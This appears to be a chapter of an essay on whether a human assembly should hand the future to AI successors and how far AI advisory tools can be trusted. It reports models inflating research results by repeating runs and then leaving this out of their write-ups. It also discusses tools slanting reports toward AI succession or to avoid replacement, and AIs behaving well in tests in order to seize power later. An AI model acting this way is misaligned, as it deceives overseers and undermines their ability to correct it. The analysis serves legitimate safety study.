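So far we have judged a successor by how closely its values match what humans want, or would want after reflection. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, question that standard. They begin with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. In an *evolutionary debunking argument*, natural selection takes the place of the pill. It shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and there is no obvious reason why this should have led us to the moral truth.

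Some of these arguments challenge particular values, such as the desire for revenge or the preference for our own species, and others challenge all our values at once. Dale and Saad admit that the arguments are extremely controversial. But even a fair chance that an argument is right should make people less confident that a successor ought to copy human values. They add that what a system should aim for depends on how much it can affect. An assistant that affects only its owner may reasonably follow the owner's preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's future should not be subject to one person's whims.

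The most ambitious arguments undermine too much to help the assembly. If evolution has discredited every human value judgement, that includes the judgement that the settlers should seek the moral truth, and the members have no standard left by which to judge the settlers. The narrower arguments are more useful because they identify specific prejudices that a successor would be better without.

They also make a good successor harder to recognize. Dale and Saad imagine an AI that learns from one such argument that tribal instincts lie behind our disregard for animals. It might then discard other beliefs with the same origin, including the belief that friends and family have a special claim on us. To human observers, an AI that was correcting an inherited prejudice would look like one whose moral judgment was getting worse, because both would seem to have stopped believing something important.

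### The case for morally reflective successors

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the unreliability of human values is a reason to hand over power. The right successors, in their view, are AIs that keep examining moral arguments and change their priorities in response to good ones. Six conditions should hold before humans let such AIs make most of the important decisions.

1. *Alignment.* There is strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. It might come from good behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or from research that reveals their motives directly.
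2. *Philosophical aptitude.* They want to find moral truths, sometimes reach views that humans do not hold, and change their minds when they meet new evidence. Professional philosophers could judge whether they are better at philosophy than the best humans.
3. *No lock-in.* They do not try to make their present values permanent, unless they have some strong reason to think those values are correct.
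4. *Coherence.* Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons, which is not yet true of today's AIs.
5. *Intelligence.* A small lead over humans might justify giving them some important decisions. For most decisions they should be immensely superior.
6. *Testing.* They have done well with lower stakes, such as running a company, and there has been a period in which humans made the biggest decisions in consultation with them.

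The conditions on lock-in and coherence are in tension. The AIs must be willing to change their values, but only for good reasons, and people who cannot settle the dispute between the total and critical-level views will struggle to say which reasons are good.

Even so, this is a lower bar than Yudkowsky's. The successor only has to do better than whatever would happen otherwise, which Bentham's Bulldog expects to be poor, so its values don't have to be exactly right. Like MacAskill, they suspect that people today are making grave moral errors without noticing, and they doubt that good advice from AI would fix this. People who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and they would probably also ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. Giving humans a veto wouldn't help either, just as it wouldn't help Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, if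 a beginner could veto his moves.

Bentham's Bulldog roughly estimates that a future run according to a compromise between reasonable moral views might have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future. They expect continued human control to produce a future that nobody steers by any moral view, which might have less than 10% of the value of the compromise, or under 1% of what is possible. MacAskill is less pessimistic, but still expects a future in which humanity survives to be less than 10% as good as it could be. These are guesses, but they show how much the two standards differ. A successor that achieved 5% of the possible value would be a disaster by Yudkowsky's standard but, on Bentham's Bulldog's figures, more than five times as good as continued human control.

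The assembly could also wait. Bentham's Bulldog replies that leaving power with humans is not obviously safer, since humans might pass it to AIs later but AIs might also pass it back. The two cases differ because the assembly could not withdraw a licence once it was granted, while a refusal would leave it free to grant one later. Waiting is also dangerous, because humans may lock in something terrible in the meantime or decide too slowly in an emergency. Bentham's Bulldog accepts part of the objection and says that an early handover should ideally be reversible through some legal process like a constitutional convention, but the assembly's licence could not be reversed.

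Some people would object to a handover even if the successor were certain to govern well, because it would take away everyone's say in their own future. They would require consent, however wise the successor was. Bentham's Bulldog points out that voters already hand decisions to representatives, and suggests that humans could keep the solar system while AIs decide what happens everywhere else. Most future minds will probably be digital, and human rule might exclude them far more thoroughly than a handover would exclude humans. That is a serious point, but the comparison with representatives is weaker, because voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election.

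### What would make a successor worthy?

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who organized the symposium that Vox reported on, asks instead what kind of being would deserve to take over, whether or not it served human purposes. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and wise that people would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. This definition describes how people would feel about a successor but not which facts about it would justify the feeling, so an AI that was very good at winning admiration could meet it.

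Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, requires even less of a successor. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he sees no reason why AIs that become smarter than people should not also become more powerful. He compares them to children, saying no parent would want a child to have an off switch, and says there is nothing "sacred about human DNA".

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answers this kind of analogy in *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?*. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AIs to the corporations we create. Instead of our children spreading through the universe and making strange new art, we might get an automated PepsiCo pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. He also separates two questions that people tend to confuse when they sympathize with AIs. An AI might be conscious, so that mistreating it would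 be wrong, and still want things that would make the future worthless.

*Superhuman Moral Standing*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, raises a related doubt about whether greatness earns authority. Schwitzgebel thinks that theories basing moral standing on the capacity for happiness, reason or a flourishing life are probably best stated in egalitarian terms, so that having much more of that capacity does not so easily give a being higher standing than ours. Even if the settlers did have higher standing, it would give them a stronger claim to good treatment, which is different from a right to rule.

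Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* gives more concrete conditions. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious and clearly consisted of many distinct individuals. He also hopes they would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Some of these would come with almost any goal, since even an AI that only pursued paperclips would study physics to make more of them, but art and music might not. These conditions concern the successors' own lives, which matter a great deal if the successors will be most of the population.

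Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI, one that tries to do what its makers want, and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction counts as zero, a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI. He thinks some unaligned AIs would meet this standard. His example, which he admits is implausible as a plan, is a civilization that evolved inside a computer simulation of the Earth. Its members would have evolved much as we did, and he doubts that their moral worth would depend on small details, such as whether the planets in the simulation were 10% smaller than real ones.

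Christiano guessed, with great uncertainty, that the flourishing of unaligned AI in general would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align it, and he said more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90%. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later reply, argues that pessimists often rely on a stereotype of an AI with alien or random preferences, like the paperclip maximizer. Christiano still treats an unaligned successor as a plan B. An aligned AI would let humanity keep thinking before doing anything irreversible, which is worth a lot to people who do not yet know what they want.

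Carlsmith doubts that the successor should be a single entity. In The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, an episode of Faggella's interview series, he suggests instead that a whole civilization that has grown wiser should inherit the future, with AI tools helping people think more clearly and do better philosophy. This fits his remarks on the balance of power, since no one system in such a civilization would have to be good enough to rule alone. The civilization would still need reliable tools, and enough members with good values to avoid being overpowered by the rest.

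### What successor trust covers

Successor trust has four parts, and a successor could fail any one while passing the rest. Its *values* are what it aims at. Its *judgement* is how well it works out what those aims require. *Stability over time* means that its values stay good, or improve, as it reflects and as later generations of AI replace the first. *Conduct without correction* is how it behaves once nobody can stop it. The views differ on what each part requires.

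| View | Values | Judgement | Stability over time | Conduct without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's sovereign AI | Exactly what humans would want after ideal reflection | Good enough to direct whole galaxies | Must never drift from those values | Must be safe with no human able to intervene |
| Bentham's Bulldog's reflective AIs | Virtuous and aimed at the moral truth, but not a copy of current human values | Better than the best humans, in philosophy as well as general intelligence | Values change only for good reasons | Required, though an early handover should be reversible |
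| Faggella's worthy successor | Such that people would gladly put it in charge | Great wisdom and capability | No separate condition | Required, since it decides the future |
| Christiano's good successor | Its control is worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI | Counts only through its effect on that value | Counts only through its effect on that value | Required, since it receives full control |
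| Carlsmith's wiser civilization | Enough members with good values to protect what matters | Improves with the help of AI tools | Growing wisdom, not fixed values | Not required of any single system, because others can check it |
| Sutton's smarter AIs | No condition | Greater intelligence than humans | No condition | No condition |

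## How reliable must a deliberation tool be?

Unlike a successor, a deliberation tool works among people who can correct it, so how reliable it must be depends on what they use it for. Three numbers matter:

expected harm = chance of an error × chance that nobody catches it × cost if nobody does

The assembly might use its tool to find arguments, check proofs, forecast consequences, criticize a draft conclusion or give a verdict on the licence. A tool that is wrong nine times out of ten can be good enough for finding arguments, but even 95% accuracy can be far too low for giving a verdict.

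### Finding arguments

Suppose the members ask for every serious objection to the licence and the tool returns 200, of which 180 are confused or repetitive. The members lose a few days to reading and keep the 20 good ones.

Mathematicians already use AI in roughly this way. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had, by its own estimate, at least an even chance of solving. They discarded 13 that were badly stated or already solved. For the remaining 87, the model's estimated chance of success averaged 62%, but it solved nine (10%).

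Those figures are useless as probabilities, but they helped identify which problems the model was more likely to solve. The model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher (24%), and only five of the other 70 (7%). The assembly could use ratings like these to decide which objections to read first without believing any of the numbers.

Omissions are the more serious error, because members can see a bad objection but not a missing one. If the tool finds 90% of the important objections, and human critics working separately would find 60% of the rest, only 4% escape both. This estimate holds if the tool's omissions are accidental. If it tends to leave out objections that count against AI settlers, the list will look just as complete, and members will discover the gap only if someone else is also searching.

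### Checking proofs

Some of the assembly's questions are mathematical. For example, the settlers' constitution might forbid any settlement from launching ships without the consent of two others, and the members might want proof that the launch software enforces this rule.

Here the tool can be almost completely untrustworthy. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs. A small program called its kernel checks every step and rejects a proof with a gap, however persuasive it looks. If the tool produces a thousand bad proofs before a good one, the assembly has wasted only computing time.

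AI systems now prove major results in this form. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in their blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. According to the hypothesis, the work needed to solve a certain puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of on-off switches in it. The puzzle is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving three switches. Anthropic announced its own refutation on the same day, and both companies had their results checked in Lean.

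To rely on such a proof, people have to trust both the checker and the statement that it checked. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares the checker to a calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not that you typed in the right sum. Anthropic therefore stated its theorem in a short file that a person could read. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider read the Lean statement for OpenAI's version and, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found it correct, although it gave a slightly weaker limit on running time than the paper did. The weaker limit still refutes the hypothesis.

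Reading the statement can be a very small part of the work. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026. Anthropic reports that the proof took eleven days and that the only Lean code people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

But statements are sometimes wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, including theorems that were true only because nothing met their conditions. (In the same way, "every settler who is on Earth and Mars at the same moment obeys the law" is true because there are no such settlers.) Two of the answers that Khaitan and colleagues threw out had exploited missing conditions in the problem statements.

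The checker can also fail. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug. A second checker did not have this bug, but The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) notes that it had a different one, and that a single proof could exploit both.

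So the assembly would need a sound checker, preferably more than one, and members or staff able to read the statement. It would not need to trust the tool's values. But little of the assembly's question takes the form of a theorem, and a theorem about the launch software does not show that the settlers will keep using it. Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every setting unless the puzzle is far too large for any computer to store, so a correct proof of a faster method may not lead to a faster program.

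### Forecasting consequences

No checker can confirm a forecast that the settlements will still be at peace in fifty years. A wrong forecast could swing votes before events showed it was wrong.

People can still judge a forecaster by its record on questions that have been answered. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Some current AI models are better calibrated than others. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

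In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, and more reasoning tended to help, but newer models were not always better. Strong models were underconfident on questions that the test treated as unknowable. They said "I don't know", which the test scored as 25% confidence, though their guesses were right much more often than that.

The assembly can correct for a tool's overconfidence if the overconfidence is consistent. If a tool is right 82% of the time when it reports 98% confidence, members can read "98%" as 82%. But if the tool reports 98% for nearly every answer, the correction does not help them find the wrong ones. The correction also works only for questions similar to those in the tool's track record, and nobody has a track record of forecasts about AI civilizations.

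The closer a forecast is to the point where the members would change their minds, the more accurate it needs to be. Suppose they would refuse the licence if the chance of war between settlements were above 20%. If the forecast is 70%, they should refuse even if it is 40 points too high. But if the forecast is 15% and the true chance is six points higher, they would grant a licence they should have refused.

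Very small probabilities deserve special suspicion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate is reliable only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose the tool calculates a one-in-a-million chance that the settlers will ever attack Earth. If there is a 1% chance that its analysis is badly wrong, and in that case the risk is 10%, the members should put the overall risk at about one in a thousand. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the one-in-a-million figure would barely change the total.

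### Criticizing a draft conclusion

Suppose the members write their own draft decision and ask the tool to find faults in it. They lose some time checking any criticism that turns out to be wrong, and the draft stays as it was if the tool misses a fault. Because they can check each criticism, they might be happy with a tool whose criticisms are right one time in five.

AI critics have already been useful on these terms. Six days before the Collatz bug was repaired, Lean's developers fixed another flaw in the kernel. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). Once Hulin had an example of the flaw, people could confirm it without trusting the model.

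Khaitan and colleagues used AI critics to look for mistakes in their Lean statements. One model translated each statement back into plain mathematical English and was told to preserve any mistakes. Another model compared the translation with the original problem. This revealed that an early draft lacked a condition, which would have made one assumption empty, and they corrected it.

The danger is that members will treat silence as approval. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the draft contains a serious fault, and the critic finds 60% of such faults and never objects to a sound draft. If it finds nothing, the chance of a serious fault falls only to about 15%:

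(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) = 0.12 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.15

That is worth knowing, but it isn't a reason to send the ships. A member who says "the AI looked at it and found no problems" is now treating the tool as a judge instead of a critic.

### Giving a verdict

A verdict is a recommendation to grant or refuse the licence, and members may follow it without retracing the investigation behind it. If they follow a mistaken "yes", they could lose everything they hoped for from the future, and they could catch the mistake in time only by redoing much of the investigation.

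A recent experiment gives some idea of how much work that could be. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes how two models tried to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human method, and each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved none.

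The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would eventually make a useless method look good. Their working notes show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. But the write-ups left out the facts readers most needed, and the researchers had to check every result themselves.

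This was one task, and newer models did better, though they had probably seen the human paper. But the problem also appears elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports an assessment in which 114 of 135 AI-written papers had integrity defects. It also suggests that checking only the finished manuscript has limits. If the assembly's tool spent a year studying the settlers and then wrote a report recommending the licence, members would need its working notes, and people able to read them, before they could rely much on the report.

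### How sure the assembly must be

Let p be the probability that the successor is good. Compared with refusing the licence, a good handover gains G and a bad one loses L. The members should expect to gain from granting the licence only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L ÷ (L + G)

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces it to work that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975. The threshold for treatment can be low or high. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

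The licence looks more like chemotherapy if the assembly can try again after refusing it. Suppose a good handover now is worth 100, a bad one is worth nothing, and refusing is worth 99 because humanity would probably reach an equally good future a little later. Then L is 99 and G is 1, so the members should be more than 99% sure that the handover would be good before they vote yes.

People who expect less from human rule will choose a much lower threshold, and so will accept a much less reliable verdict. Bentham's Bulldog's guesses, for example, imply that a good successor is worth about ten times as much as continued human control. If human control is worth 1, a good successor 10 and a bad one 0, then L is 1 and G is 9, so a 10% chance of a good successor would be enough. The rest of the calculations here use the 99% threshold.

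Suppose the members begin at even odds and consult a tool that is right 95% of the time, whether the successor is good or bad. Out of 200 votes, 100 would be on good successors and 100 on bad ones. The tool would recommend 95 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones, so a "yes" should leave the members 95% sure that the successor is good. The assembly should still refuse, even though the tool is excellent by most standards. If it followed all 100 recommendations, it would gain 95 × 1, or 95, and lose 5 × 99, or 495.

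For a "yes" to take the members from even odds to 99% confidence, the tool would have to be right 99% of the time. If they were already about 84% sure for other reasons, a "yes" from a tool that is right 95% of the time would be just enough.

### A tool that might favour AI succession

So far the tool's errors have been equally likely in either direction. But an AI tool might favour AI successors, because of its training or because it has aims of its own. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tool is partial, meaning that it always recommends the licence, and that otherwise it is right 95% of the time as before. In a thousand votes at even odds, the results would be:

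| | Good successor | Bad successor |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" from an impartial tool | 380 | 20 |
| "Yes" from a partial tool | 100 | 100 |
| "No" from an impartial tool | 20 | 380 |
| "No" from a partial tool | 0 | 0 |

The tool recommends the licence 600 times, and the successor is good in 480 of them, so a "yes" raises the members' confidence that the successor is good from 50% to only 80%. It recommends refusal 400 times, and the successor is bad in 380 of them, so a "no" makes them 95% sure that the successor is bad. The possible partiality greatly weakens the "yes" but doesn't affect the "no", because a partial tool never recommends refusal.

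Making the tool cleverer would not solve this. Even if it never made a mistake when impartial, a "yes" would raise the probability only to 500 in 600, or 83%. With such a tool, the chance of partiality would still have to be about 1% or lower for a "yes" to take the members from even odds to 99%.

With these numbers, members who begin at even odds will refuse no matter what the tool answers, since 80% and 5% are both below 99%, so they have no reason to consult it about how to vote. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes the same point about medical tests, which are useful only if the result might change what the doctor does.

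The tool becomes useful when the members are near the threshold, and there it is much better at stopping a handover than at approving one. Suppose they are 99.5% sure from their other evidence that the successor is good, and are about to grant the licence. A "no" from the tool should lower their confidence to about 91%, so they should stop. A "no" should stop anyone who was less than about 99.95% sure beforehand. A "yes" changes the decision only for members who were between about 96% and 99% sure.

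Part of this difference comes from the direction of the suspected partiality. If the tool might be partial *against* AI succession, a "yes" would be the more surprising answer and would have as much weight as one from a tool known to be impartial. Members who began at even odds would still be only 95% sure after hearing it. A "no" would be weaker evidence than before, but it should still stop anyone who began less than about 99.7% sure. When a bad handover does 99 times as much harm as a good one does good, modest evidence is enough to stop it, whichever way the tool is partial.

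One objection is that this gives a veto to anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that warnings of extreme catastrophes should need less proof than other warnings, replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are very far from tiny. The same is true of the assembly, whose members would be reacting to a fall from 99.5% to 91%.

A "no" also need not be final. Doctors can often investigate further instead of treating a disease or ruling it out, as *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes. But if every delay exposed humanity to a serious risk of extinction, L would shrink, and a needless "no" could also be a disaster.

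The calculation assumes that a biased tool always recommends the licence, but a strategic one might sometimes answer "no" to appear impartial when doing so would barely set back its aims.

### Asking five copies

The members might hope to raise the tool's accuracy from 95% to 99% by asking five copies and following the majority. If the copies made their mistakes independently, three or more would be wrong on the same question only about 0.12% of the time.

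But copies of one system have the same training, and often the same blind spots. Suppose that on 5% of questions a shared misconception leads every copy to the same wrong answer. The majority will be wrong on those questions however many copies the assembly asks, so an answer that five copies agree on is still only 95% likely to be right, the same as an answer from one copy.

Using different systems helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers will both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

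p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Two checkers that each accept 5% of false claims will both accept 0.25% of them if their errors are independent and 5% if their errors coincide. In one set of tests, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. With those correlations, two checkers with 5% error rates would both accept about 2.0% of false claims if they came from the same family and about 1.5% if they came from different families. Even this small advantage was inconsistent in the tests, because the models varied so much in accuracy that the choice of family hardly mattered.

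Larger panels have the same trouble. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, a thousand times over, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. He estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Five copies with identical errors have a φ of 1, so they are worth one vote. Kohli's nine judges had a φ of 0.391 and were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Panels of people were worth roughly twice as many independent votes, which is a reason to keep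 human critics even where they are individually less accurate.

Many of Kohli's models are now old, but newer models also get the same questions wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all 67 were wrong on the same 5.2% of questions in one set of mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have been right on more than 94.8%. More accurate models may not help either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they shared more of their errors.

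Careful selection can do somewhat better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels of language models chosen for diversity with equally capable panels, and the diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per hundred questions, on a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam. The diverse panels also left 5.5 more questions per hundred unanswered on that test, which suits an assembly that has time to wait.

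Counting votes is also a poor way to use a varied panel. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models. At least one was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. If fourteen tools recommended the licence and one objected, the members would do better to read the objection than to report the vote count.

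## Does a tool need less trust because it is bounded and has no goals?

Asking more tools, or more varied ones, does little to counter an aim they all share. The assembly could instead look for a tool that has no aims, or one with so little power that its aims hardly matter. Members would not have to rely on the good will of such a tool, whereas they would have to rely on a successor's.

### What "bounded" and "non-agentic" can mean

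A *bounded* system is limited in what it can do. The assembly could confine its tool to one domain, such as the trial settlement's legal records, and limit it to an hour of computing per question. Staff could wipe its memory after each answer so that it couldn't carry a plan over to the next question. They could let it display text but not send messages, run programs or spend money. If the tool pursues goals at all, its designers could try to keep them short-term. If its only goal were to finish the current answer, events ten years later would not affect whether it achieved that goal.

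A *non-agentic* system does not choose its outputs to bring about results it prefers. A system can be bounded or non-agentic without being both. A chess program pursues a win but can only move pieces on a board, while a forecasting system might have no goals and still answer questions about anything.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on the actions open to a system, its preferences among outcomes, and its intelligence. They argue that removing any one of the three greatly reduces the danger. A highly intelligent system that schemes but can take no actions cannot affect the world, and one with no preferences has no reason to use its powers toward any particular end.

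A tool's preferences can be easy to miss. On their account, a program that learns to classify things purely from observed examples has no preferences, but it gains one if its designers give one class double weight. A tool designed to count a missed crime as twice as bad as a false alarm would therefore have a preference, though the assembly might well want it to have that preference.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

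Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes four types of advanced AI. An *oracle* answers questions. A *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next. A *sovereign* has an open-ended mandate to act in the world to pursue broad, long-range aims. (Yudkowsky uses the word more narrowly, for an AI with exactly the right values.) A *tool* works like ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet, and is not an agent.

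A system would be an oracle if the assembly asked it how likely war between settlements was, and a genie if the assembly told it to negotiate a safer licence with the settlers, who would themselves be sovereigns.

Bostrom did not think tools were automatically safe. Software that solves hard problems often searches through a vast number of candidates for one that scores well, and the result may be something nobody had in mind. In one experiment he describes, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning circuit was a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A search for plans to keep the peace between settlements could likewise return one that works by disabling everybody who might interfere. People who carried out this plan without understanding it could lose power even though the software had no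 goal of taking it.

Eric Drexler was more hopeful in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time, as a translation program does. Even developing new services could be a set of such tasks. The assembly could use one service to find relevant records, another to check calculations and a third to write objections, without any of them having a stake in the vote. Drexler also pointed out that a system can be optimized to give good advice without being optimized to get people to accept it.

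### Why following instructions might tolerate more error

Many current AI systems can work towards goals for a long time when told to, so the assembly may have to use a tool that is less limited than Drexler's services. In his November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that such an AI could have quite strange motives and still be safe.

The essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Carlsmith reconstructs the book's central argument roughly as follows.

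1. Current training methods give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most like is worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world.
4. So if people build superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will take over and make the future worthless.

Carlsmith finds the first step plausible and grants value fragility for the sake of argument. But he thinks this shows only that current methods cannot produce a sovereign AI worth having. Instead, people could aim for an *instruction-following AI*, which carries out instructions, accepts correction and does not seize power, even if its values are imperfect.

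A sovereign AI judges which action leads to the best future, while an instruction-following AI checks whether each action follows the instructions and rejects any that doesn't. The instruction-following AI does not try to maximize how often it follows instructions over its lifetime.

Suppose the assembly tells its tool to report all the evidence against the licence, and the tool predicts that an honest report will lead members to replace it with a less honest tool. A tool with the goal of producing as many honest reports as possible might slant this one to avoid being replaced, whereas an instruction-following tool would report honestly and let the members replace it. The instruction-following tool could still work towards a distant result, but only because an instruction required it.

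Carlsmith also thinks that small errors matter less in a rule about actions than in a long-run goal. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some unusual cases. But two honest people would also disagree about some far-fetched cases, and their friends could still trust them both. Similarly, a slightly wrong concept of a cat is usually good enough to recognize a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, though it might fail badly if someone used it to search for the most catlike image possible. He suggests that honesty works more like recognition, because honest people rule out dishonest actions and choose among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

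The AI also only needs to behave well in the situations it actually encounters. Image classifiers misread specially designed pictures in ways no human would, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. It matters little if the assembly's tool would behave bizarrely in command of a fleet, as long as nobody puts it in command of one. Even if it does get a dangerous opportunity, it can fail to follow its instructions and still be safe, for example by producing nonsense without trying to gain power. To show that such an AI is bound to fail, someone would have to argue that slightly wrong motives for following instructions lead to catastrophic power-seeking, and Carlsmith has not seen that argument made.

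An AI with perfect long-run values would fail his test for safe instruction-following. The classic argument for AI takeover implies that it too would take control, because it could do more good with the future than flawed humans would. As the assembly's tool, it might slant its reports towards whichever vote it judged best. A good tool has to leave the decision to humans even when it could make a better one, so it isn't simply a weaker version of a good successor.

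### The objection from unfamiliar situations

In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent AI would "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment", because it would be more intelligent and have more options. They compare it with humans. Our ancestors' appetites led them to eat nourishing food and have children, but the invention of ice cream and condoms showed that those appetites were for something else.

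Rules are also less reliable when an AI has more options. Suppose someone tells an AI to make as much money as it can over ten years without lying. A capable AI may find a way to gain power that involves no lies, and if its makers forbid that, it may find another. Carlsmith considers this a serious problem for AIs that pursue long-term goals under constraints. It is a smaller problem for a tool that answers one question and stops.

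He replies that an AI's move into unfamiliar situations need not be sudden. People could make an AI more intelligent only while it has no opportunity to seize power, and test it thoroughly at the new level before trusting it with more. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work. If the assembly's tool cannot tell which 1% of its answers the staff will examine, giving the other 99% does not put it in an unfamiliar situation.

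Carlsmith does not claim to have ruled out an AI that behaves well in tests to gain power later. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability. It seems "extremely dangerous" to him to rely on strange drives to stop AIs smarter than humans from seeking power, and he says people should be "trying extremely hard not to bet on it".

So the assembly can take some comfort from his argument if its tool is moderately capable and has few chances to do harm, but much less if the tool is a superintelligence. Yet he hopes that people will one day have safe superintelligent help with questions like the assembly's, such as which AIs, if any, to make sovereign. The assembly would most like to use a superintelligent tool for this question, but he thinks that kind is the hardest to make safe.

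### A predictor with no goals

A more radical idea is to build an AI that has no goals to go wrong. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed one such design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It has a world model, which generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both account for uncertainty. One intended use is to help people build superintelligent AI more safely.

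The user enters a statement and the system returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" gets 0.05. LawZero is a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system.

For a harder question, the system would weigh several explanations:

probability of the statement = Σ (probability of each explanation × probability of the statement if that explanation is right)

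Suppose a member enters "Two settlements will go to war within fifty years", and there are two explanations of why the settlements are at peace now. The first, that the settlers value peace, has a 70% chance of being right and would make the risk of war 5%. The second, that they are still too weak to fight, has a 30% chance and would make the risk 60%. The answer is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 21.5%. A member who disagrees can see that most of the risk comes from the second explanation and look for evidence for or against it.

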